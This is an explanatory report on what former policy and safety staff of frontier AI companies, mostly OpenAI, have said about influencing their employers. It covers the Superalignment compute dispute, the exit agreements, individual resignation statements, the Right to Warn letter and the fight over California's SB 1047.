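# What former policy and safety staff of frontier AI companies have said about influence from inside

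## The people who left and the ways staff can influence a company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. They also employ people to make the technology safer and to study how companies and governments should govern it. Since 2024 some of these people have resigned, most of them from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and have said publicly how much they could change from within. Their statements bear on whether someone who wants AI to be developed safely can change a frontier company by working there. The question is most awkward for policy staff, because their company also lobbies lawmakers about the rules it will have to follow.

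People who have thought professionally about whether to work at these companies disagree. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024 for more independence. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still told readers wondering whether to apply that most people could hardly find a job with more impact. The careers charity 80,000 Hours is less enthusiastic in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It advises that some safety and governance jobs at these companies may be among the best available, but that a wish to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take one.

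### Five channels

"Influence from inside" can mean influence over what the company publishes, releases, spends on safety or asks of lawmakers. An employee can have a lot of influence over one of these and none over another, so it helps to consider them separately.

Publishing research is the oldest of these ways to influence a company. Brundage's teams published work on the effects of language models on society, the regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance, which is the use of control over AI chips as a policy tool. OpenAI reviews what its researchers publish. Brundage helped write several versions of the rules and considered some limits reasonable, but he eventually found the rules too restrictive for his own work. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing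 say in what was appropriate to publish.

A second channel is advice to executives and the board, which was Brundage's last job at OpenAI. He wrote that he had already told both "a fair amount" about the gaps he saw. What they did with the advice is not public. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article on his departure, reports one reader's inference that the executives were not listening, but Brundage did not say so. He did say that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree that the company was unready for much more capable AI, which suggests that leaders can agree with an adviser and still not close the gaps.

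Staff can also shape how the company tests and releases its models. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave before release. He also credits them with driving the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. Anyone can read these cards, so this result of inside work is visible to the public. This is Brundage's own account, though, and a testing programme can exist for years without delaying a launch.

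The fourth channel is the internal competition for staff and computing power, and in the best-documented case the safety team lost. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to that date, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI sets computing budgets every quarter and takes requests for extra capacity in between, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests.

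The pledge was vague. One source said that nobody told the team whether the 20 per cent would come evenly or mostly in the fourth year, and OpenAI had announced that "many teams" would contribute, so a shortfall for this one team does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The sources also attributed the trouble to the loss of Ilya Sutskever, the cofounder who led the team with Jan Leike. He stopped working at OpenAI after joining the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and nobody left on the team had the standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the shortage began in the team's first days. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

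Finally, staff can try to influence the company's position on laws. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols from the largest developers, arguing that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level. There are few examples of staff changing such a position. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* offers one, reporting that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, "prompting meaningful clarifications and commitments". It does not identify the commitments, but the document in question may plausibly be OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). This says that the company had given nothing to super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had supported one called Leading the Future in a personal capacity.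 Even if this is the right document, it clarified who was funding the political activity but did not change OpenAI's positions on legislation.

### Policy research, lobbying and safety work

Technical safety staff, policy researchers and lobbyists do different jobs, though outsiders often group them together. Technical safety staff work on the models. For example, the Superalignment team published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one. Policy researchers study how companies and governments should govern AI, and their employer may not welcome an honest answer. Lobbyists, whose department is usually called "government affairs", "public policy" or "global affairs", take the company's position as given and try to persuade lawmakers of it.

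OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists "direct lobbying and advocacy" among the company's methods. A global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a former Democratic political strategist, does this work and hires people with relevant experience. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported three recruits for state policy: a former chief of staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers who had since run Amazon's public policy work in New York, a Republican who had managed public policy for Meta, and a cyber policy specialist from the security industry. Someone who joins "the policy team" of a frontier company could get this kind of job or one like Brundage's old one, and the two offer very different chances of influencing the company's decisions.

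The line between research and advocacy can blur. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on reporting by Wired, he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company. OpenAI responded that its economic research had expanded and remained rigorous, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle News. Anthropic has separated the two functions. In March 2026 it combined three research teams into an Anthropic Institute under its cofounder Jack Clark, while a Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles subjects on which the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives". Both units still answer to the same company, and it is too early to know how much candour the separation will allow.

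Brundage thought the case for working outside was stronger for policy research than for safety and security work. His reasons were that readers discount policy proposals from a company with money at stake, however careful the author, and that an insider's judgement of colleagues is bound to carry some bias. Safety researchers, by contrast, gain resources inside a company that are hard to get elsewhere, such as the stronger models, greater computing power and better experimental infrastructure that 80,000 Hours lists. Brundage added that OpenAI still needed some people internally to push for good policy stances. Independent researchers can publish criticism of the company's position on a bill, but they don't take part in deciding it.

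### Three teams at OpenAI

Much of the testimony concerns three teams that no longer exist. All three dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the more capable systems that might follow it. By OpenAI's definition, an AGI would work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value.

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces Superalignment and gives it four years to solve its problem.
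- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign. OpenAI disbands the team and reassigns the remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count.
- 25 September 2024: Altman announces a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Its task, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes it, is to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.
- 23 October 2024: Brundage announces his resignation and the end of AGI Readiness, the team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its economists move to the new chief economist, the other members scatter, and some projects go to Mission Alignment.
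- February 2026: Platformer reports that OpenAI has disbanded Mission Alignment too and transferred its seven employees. Achiam becomes "chief futurist". OpenAI calls this a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*.
- August 2026: Achiam leaves the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the heads of safety systems and of ethics among the other departures.

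A team's work may continue under another name, so the end of a team is weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. He also estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024, though this is one former employee's count. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Still, the team that took over Brundage's projects in October 2024 no longer existed a year and a half later, and it is hard to build influence in a company when the team with the expertise keeps changing.

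### Why few people spoke before mid-2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Much of their pay was equity in the company, and the exit papers made even vested equity, the part they had already earned, depend on a promise never to criticise OpenAI. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who obtained the agreement, wrote that it lasted for life and that even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign could also lose their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Obsolete dates the practice to 2019 at the latest.

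Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to forfeit equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he had signed nothing, he was free to describe the terms to Piper, whose report appeared on 17 May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Within days Vox had obtained leaked company documents containing the equity terms, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. Altman's signature makes his denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read the clause.

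On 23 May OpenAI backed down and told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units. It promised to remove the language from future exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released former staff from their promise not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

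Given this history, a friendly or empty farewell from before May 2024 is poor evidence that the person was content. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously two days before the release, some for fear of losing their equity. William Saunders, who resigned from Superalignment in February 2024, at first gave no reason and answered "no comment" when someone asked, but by August he had signed a public letter with Kokotajlo that criticised the company. Silence after May 2024 is also ambiguous, because people with mutual agreements stayed bound and ordinary confidentiality duties survived. At least one released employee asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning that the agreement had ever existed. When a group of current and former staff went public in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific charges thin and pointed to confidentiality duties as a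 possible reason.

### Who is missing from the record

People who resign and then explain why are not a representative sample of those who tried to change a company. Someone whose advice the executives usually took has less reason to leave, and someone who stays has to consider their salary and colleagues before speaking. Kokotajlo said that he could not speak to the reasoning behind all the other resignations. Those who do speak also have different reasons to be gentle or harsh. Obsolete points out that a leaver who thinks the leadership can still be persuaded has a motive to be gentle, since harsh words might deter safety-minded recruits, while one who has given up on the leadership loses little by being harsh. A leaver's new employer matters too. Fortune (2025) noted that Todor Markov was working for Anthropic, a direct competitor, by the time he attacked Altman's honesty in a 2025 court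 declaration.

Nearly all of these people worked at OpenAI, which went through a boardroom revolt and very rapid growth in the same period. Few similar accounts have come from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This may be because staff there have more influence, or only because fewer of them have left and talked.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without these staff. Kokotajlo felt that he had "probably made a positive difference" in his two years at OpenAI, but there is no way to test this. The company's shift on state laws is just as hard to attribute. In 2024 it told California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. By July 2026, Lehane (2026) was praising the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The Illinois law includes independent audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode,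 a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support for the audits, and guessed that it had seen its earlier approach failing. Lehane said these states were going to regulate anyway, and the only open question was how. Neither man mentioned OpenAI's own policy researchers, who may have argued for the change for years or had nothing to do with it.

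## What individuals said when they resigned

In his post of October 2024, Brundage explained his resignation in more detail than most other staff have in their published statements. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness, which he called "essentially my dream job". The post is friendly to the company, perhaps partly because of the circumstances in which he wrote it. He thanked 29 people, including Altman and Kwon, for comments on earlier drafts. OpenAI had also offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, on terms that gave it no right to review what he published. He had not yet decided whether to accept. The post probably leaves out his harshest opinions of the company.

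### Brundage's three reasons

His first reason was that the job kept him from doing too much of his research. He had no time for some topics he thought important, and it was hard to publish on others because OpenAI had become so prominent and its output was reviewed "from so many different angles". A junior researcher, who had no hand in writing the review rules, would presumably have had even less freedom to publish. Publications were a sensitive matter on the board too. Fortune (2024) recalled that Altman had once rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

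Brundage also wanted to be less biased and more credible. He most wanted to warn that AI was improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act sooner, but he found that people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from the industry. He expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems by leaving, but thought enough was public to make his case.

Brundage's third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle more powerful AI from the world's readiness, which included the ability to regulate OpenAI and its competitors. He had already given his advice on OpenAI's readiness, and he believed he could do more for the world's readiness from outside. This reason is the hardest to interpret because he did not say how much of his advice OpenAI had followed. He could have finished because the company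 had acted on his advice or because there was no point in repeating it. He could not say which of the three reasons mattered most.

The most quoted line of Brundage's post is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that the world was not ready either, but treated whether they were on course to be ready in time as a separate question, which he left open. He thought the answer depended on safety culture, regulation and how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

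Brundage said that people should work at OpenAI "in many/most cases". He argued that regulation settles few of the important decisions about frontier AI, which leaves them to the people at the company, and that everyone who works there affects its culture. He applied this even to staff who make the models more capable or build products, provided they use their influence to make things safer.

Brundage's advice is consistent with his leaving and with his argument that outsiders should do more of the policy research, if one considers who the research is for. An OpenAI executive, unlike a legislator, may well listen to a colleague more readily than to an outside critic. Working inside therefore weakens research meant to persuade governments much more than it weakens advice to the company. This would also explain why he wanted some people to stay at OpenAI and push for good policy positions.

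Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, started from a similar premise in 2026 and joined OpenAI. In his Hyperdimensional essay *That Untravell'd World*, he argued that the companies would shape, if not fully make, some of the most important decisions about governing frontier AI. He felt his ideas about this would stay "hopelessly abstract" until he worked at such a company. Ball said this followed from his own career and that other people could do good policy work outside. Because the essay explains why he took the job, it is evidence of what a policy specialist hopes to achieve at OpenAI. He will only be able to say later how much of that was possible.

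### What Brundage said after leaving

Brundage became more critical once he was independent. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" (Fortune, 2025). The dispute was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it was worried about misuse. Brundage argued that a new company post on safety misrepresented that caution and subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, an employee trying to influence a release from inside would lose the argument by default if their worry was plausible but unproven.

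In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits of frontier AI companies but does not carry them out. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he said. He hoped that customers, insurers, investors or governments would pressure the companies. Insurers, for example, could refuse to cover a business that relies on a model unless the model had been independently audited.

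In a paper for the launch, Brundage and more than 30 others proposed four levels of assurance. Level 4 would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, and Kahn compared it to the evaluations companies already commission. External red teaming, which Brundage had listed among his teams' achievements at OpenAI, seems to belong near the bottom of this scale. He hasn't disowned that work, but he evidently thinks voluntary arrangements made by staff are not enough.

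AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and some of its donors were current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. Brundage described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Still, neither his criticism in 2025 nor his campaign for audits amounts to advice against working at OpenAI, since a person can believe both that good people should join the company and that the public should not have to rely on them.

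### Gretchen Krueger's list of repairs

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, resigned on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She announced it on X eight days later. According to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), she made her decision independently of them, but shared their concerns and had others of her own.

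Most of Krueger's list was about how OpenAI ran itself. She wanted the company to improve how it made and documented decisions, enforce its policies better, and be more open and accountable. She also asked it to take more care in using its own technology and to do more to limit the effects on inequality, rights and the environment. Leike complained that safety research lacked resources. More computing power would have helped with that, but it would have done little for Krueger's list, because a company can have well-funded researchers and still keep poor records of why it released a product.

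Krueger also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by trying to "sow division among those raising concerns". She did not want people to treat the various worries as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". She was probably thinking of the long quarrel between people who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, and people who worry about losing control of future systems. Krueger sympathized with both sides. Her list mentioned inequality and rights, and she shared the concerns of Sutskever and Leike, whose team worked on controlling future systems.

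She gave no examples in the thread, so it does not show which decisions went wrong or whether she had tried to change them. She posted it the day before OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, so she may have been cautious, though she did not say so. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider.

### Where other staff found their influence limited

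Other people who left named different obstacles, and some described several. The table gives the main one in each case.

| Person | Position | Left | Main obstacle | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Publishing | Probably did some good, but should have left sooner |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher, OpenAI | May 2024 | Company decision-making | Many internal processes needed repair |
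| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Computing power | Products came before safety |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Publishing | Policy research is often better done outside |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | November 2024 | Trust in the company | Harder to help AGI "go well" |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, OpenAI | Late 2024 | No suitable team | Could do more outside |
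| Tom Cunningham | Economist, OpenAI | September 2025 | Publishing | Research was drifting into advocacy |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safety researcher, Anthropic | February 2026 | Unspecified pressures | Hard to keep to what matters most |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | February 2026 | Product decisions | Advertising would tempt OpenAI to break its rules |

Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. The people who spoke to Kahn in 2024 supported his account, so this is one of the better-attested claims in any resignation statement. His more famous remark, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is a judgement about priorities and is harder to check. Altman conceded that OpenAI had much left to do on safety. He and Brockman then published a longer reply, which the blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI* "seemed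 to say exactly nothing new".

Former staff agree most about publishing. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say, and he described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Brundage made a much milder complaint two months later.

Cunningham's complaint in 2025 concerned economic research, which Brundage's AGI Readiness team had handled until October 2024. Wired reported in December 2025, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings about the economic effects of AI. Kwon replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves unclear what happens to findings about problems the company has no solution for. The three men who left worked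 on different subjects and left at different times, so a single bad manager or a dispute over one paper is unlikely to explain the trouble.

Kokotajlo was also disappointed about legislation. He told Goldman that the plan in 2022 was for AI companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers could then use those commitments as a template. If this had worked, safety staff would have influenced the law by doing their jobs well. He said OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan, though it did not surprise him.

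Kokotajlo also thought that staff focused on AGI safety were losing influence, and that the removal of three safety-minded board members after Altman's brief dismissal had "sort of sealed the deal". He admitted that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes, so this part of his account is an impression, but his explanation of how opinion forms inside a company does not depend on such access. He said that what counts as a reasonable view depends on what most colleagues think and on their incentives, so it is unsurprising that each company concludes that humanity would benefit if it won the race to AGI. If he is right, people who join a company to change it may find their own opinions changing instead. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company agreed "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

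Rosie Campbell's farewell message to colleagues was warmer. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers using its models, and had then worked with Brundage on policy research. She was glad that the company had supported "neglected, slightly weird" subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. But after Brundage left and AGI Readiness closed, she saw no place to continue her work at OpenAI. She also said that some of the previous year's changes had unsettled her.

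Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that the promises would not last because the new business created "strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Her prediction concerns a specific product, and outsiders can check it over time.

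Sharma left Anthropic in the same week with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, not just AI. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and said he planned to study poetry. The letter suggests that staff at a company with a reputation for caution feel such pressures too. But the passages Tech Brew reported do not mention a decision he tried and failed to change, so they reveal little about how much influence he had.

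Joshua Achiam is unusual because he made his best-known criticism while still working at OpenAI. In October 2025, when he was head of Mission Alignment, several advocates of AI regulation complained that OpenAI had subpoenaed them for documents. Achiam wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. The Decoder reported that he defended OpenAI's right to join debates about regulation and agreed that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was "out to get us". But he did not want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and he warned that abuses of power grow out of many small, borderline choices that nobody opposes.

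OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team about four months later, though there is no evidence that one event caused the other. Achiam said that the team's research was "wrapping up", and he kept a senior title until he left in the summer of 2026. Several executives left at around the same time, and Axios collected explanations that were hard to reconcile. Brockman spoke publicly of a change in corporate focus, while an unnamed source called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

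### The difficulty of inferring motives

People who resign know firsthand whether a reviewer blocked their paper or whether their team received its computing power, so their statements are good evidence on such questions, even if the company disagrees about the cause. They are much weaker evidence of why someone left, because most people have several reasons and choose which to publish. Readers also add their own explanations. Some suspected that Brundage left because OpenAI was trying to become a for-profit company. He had been uneasy in 2019, when it created its first for-profit arm, but he wrote at the time that he had come to accept the idea, and he did not mention the subject among his reasons for leaving.

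Journalists can also be tempted to give a single explanation when several people leave at once. Tech Brew described the departures of February 2026 as safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. That description fits Hitzig's resignation well, but it doesn't fit two of Tech Brew's examples, cofounders of Musk's company xAI who had posted friendly farewells and whom Musk claimed to have pushed out.

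Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI since 2021, resigned with a short message to colleagues. He said he had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, a period that began with the attempt to dismiss Altman. These had made it harder to trust that his work would "benefit the world long-term", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. In a later discussion on an internet forum, one participant thought that neither Ngo nor Brundage had given safety policies as a reason for leaving. Another read Ngo's message very differently and thought Brundage's harsh comments since his departure made the connection to safety policies clear.

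A former OpenAI employee then joined the discussion to explain his own departure. He was almost certainly Ngo, since the others were arguing about Ngo's message and he replied in the first person. He wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in his decision, but bad safety policies had not. He sympathised with companies over their policies because it is hard to know which ones are right at this stage. He thought many of the policies that he and other safety advocates had demanded were mostly for show, because they proved that a company was willing to make sacrifices but did little to improve safety. A company can respond to complaints about its policies by improving them, but employees who don't trust its leaders have little reason to believe the improvements will last.

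Ngo wanted OpenAI to improve its security, but he said this was not why he left. If it had been, he would have tried harder to find out what protections the company already had, and would have made specific objections internally before resigning. Those two steps are a useful test for other cases. Brundage largely passes, since he told executives and the board about the gaps he saw before he left. Achiam objected to the subpoenas while he was still employed and could have lost his job. Krueger did not say in her thread whether she had raised every item on her list with her managers.

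## Joint letters by former staff on whistleblowing, SB 1047 and OpenAI's restructuring

A joint letter usually asks someone else to act, so outsiders can check later whether they did. It is a poorer guide than a resignation statement to what any one signatory saw at work, because the text has to suit everyone who signs it. Between June 2024 and April 2025, former staff, sometimes with current colleagues, signed five prominent documents of this kind. The first was about the freedom of staff to speak, the next two were about SB 1047, and the last two were about OpenAI's plan to change its legal structure.

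### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that AI could bring great benefits, but that its risks ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that AI companies know things about their systems' abilities and safeguards that nobody else knows, and have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. In their view, until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except their company,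 which may itself be ignoring the problem.

The letter's signatories also pointed to a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protections cover people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal to take. An employee who reported the release of a dangerous model might therefore have no protection.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

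1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an expert independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

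The fourth goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Kokotajlo later told The Markup, in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), that an independent body was needed because worried employees would sometimes be wrong and sometimes right, and somebody with expertise had to be able to tell which.

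Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind employee who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of a frontier AI company to sign by name. The six anonymous signatories were two former OpenAI employees and all four current ones. The current employees' anonymity fits the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation, although they may have had other reasons for avoiding publicity. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, so the letter is much better evidence about that company than about the industry it addressed.

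OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said its whistleblower policy protected staff's right to raise issues with any government agency. This answer did not address the letter's harder requests, because a right to approach a government agency is much narrower than a right to speak publicly or consult an independent organisation. The company had already promised in May to drop the non-disparagement terms, so the letter did not cause that change.

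The letter had more effect in Sacramento. On 18 June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), with three paragraphs from the letter. The bill already protected employees who told the state's attorney general that a developer was breaking its rules. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, now agreed to expand these protections. By August the bill also protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the kind of case that the letter said existing law missed.

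Earlier reports about OpenAI's exit agreements also contributed to the protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she helped add them because people in the industry felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Still, the committee probably paid attention to the letter, since it quoted the letter and then recommended something close to the letter's proposals. Few other attempts by AI company staff to influence policy have left such clear evidence of an effect.

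### OpenAI's opposition and the reply of two former employees

SB 1047 applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The committee estimated that this was about ten times the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the time. A developer would have had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, be able to shut the model down, and assess whether it could cause critical harm. The June draft defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill also required independent audits and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

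OpenAI's letter of opposition, dated 21 August 2024, came from Kwon, who made three main arguments for leaving frontier models to the federal government:

- Weapons risks are a matter of national security, and states that compete with federal agencies for scarce experts would weaken both.
- The bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.
- Federal work was already under way, including an executive order, voluntary commitments by the companies and several bills in Congress that OpenAI supported.

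OpenAI saw a role for the states in narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener responded that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since Kwon did object to enforcement by state bodies, though he did not call any of the safety duties unworkable.

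Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. OpenAI's lobbying against the bill left them "disappointed but not surprised". The reasons they gave for their distrust included the exit agreements, a security breach and an early release of GPT-4 in India that broke the company's own safety procedures.

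They argued that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, the federal law could override California's. Existing federal efforts did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. This is a good answer to the request to wait, but it does not address Kwon's point about expertise, which would matter if a state agency had to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

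They also thought that OpenAI's opposition to the bill raised questions about how strong its voluntary commitments were. Developers had already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do most of what the bill required. The main difference was that the bill would make them show the public that they were keeping their promises and hold them accountable if they were not. If OpenAI meant to keep its promises anyway, the extra cost of complying with a law should have been modest. A company can have honest reasons to prefer a promise to a law, such as the freedom to change its methods as it learns, but Kwon did not make that argument in his letter.

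The bill would have covered anyone who did business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters out of the state. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. Kwon had also quoted Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might not release their models in California. The reply did not address that possibility, although few companies would lightly give up so large a market.

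The two men contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Both men disliked some of the amendments. Anthropic had asked, among other things, for the removal of a proposed state agency to oversee frontier models, according to The Markup. The bill that passed both houses at the end of August included changes Anthropic had sought, as Crouse reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (2024). The comparison shows that a frontier company could negotiate the details of a state safety law and still accept it. It is less clear that OpenAI had refused to engage, because Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion.

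OpenAI told TechCrunch that it strongly disagreed with the letter's description of its position, and pointed to its support for federal bills. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as supporting regulation. Altman had told Congress that governments should intervene, and OpenAI could reasonably say that it had always meant the federal government. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought a company that calls for regulation and then opposes the first serious bill should not get credit for the call.

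The letter reveals little about whether policy staff can influence lobbying. Both men had left OpenAI months before the company sent its own letter, and they did not describe any internal debate about the bill. Policy researchers may have argued for it and lost, or the lobbyists may never have asked them. The letter does show that two people who had worked on safety and governance no longer trusted the company and thought their remaining influence was with lawmakers.

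Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented the India release or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because the bill's safety requirements covered only models much larger than any that existed in 2024, and the committee thought GPT-4 was unlikely to cause a critical harm.

### The statement of September 2024

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, a much larger group published a separate statement supporting it. The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon give people better access to biological weapons and cyberattacks, and called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions. Unlike Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter, the passages reporters quoted contained no accusations against any company, which must have made the statement easier to sign.

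Counts of the signatories vary. Tech.co, in *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, counted 113 current and former employees. Axios, in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, reported around 120, and the bill's sponsors later claimed more than 120. 113 is the most precise count for the day of publication, and the others may be rounded or include late signatures. The sponsors called all the signatories "employees", which is misleading because many had already left their companies.

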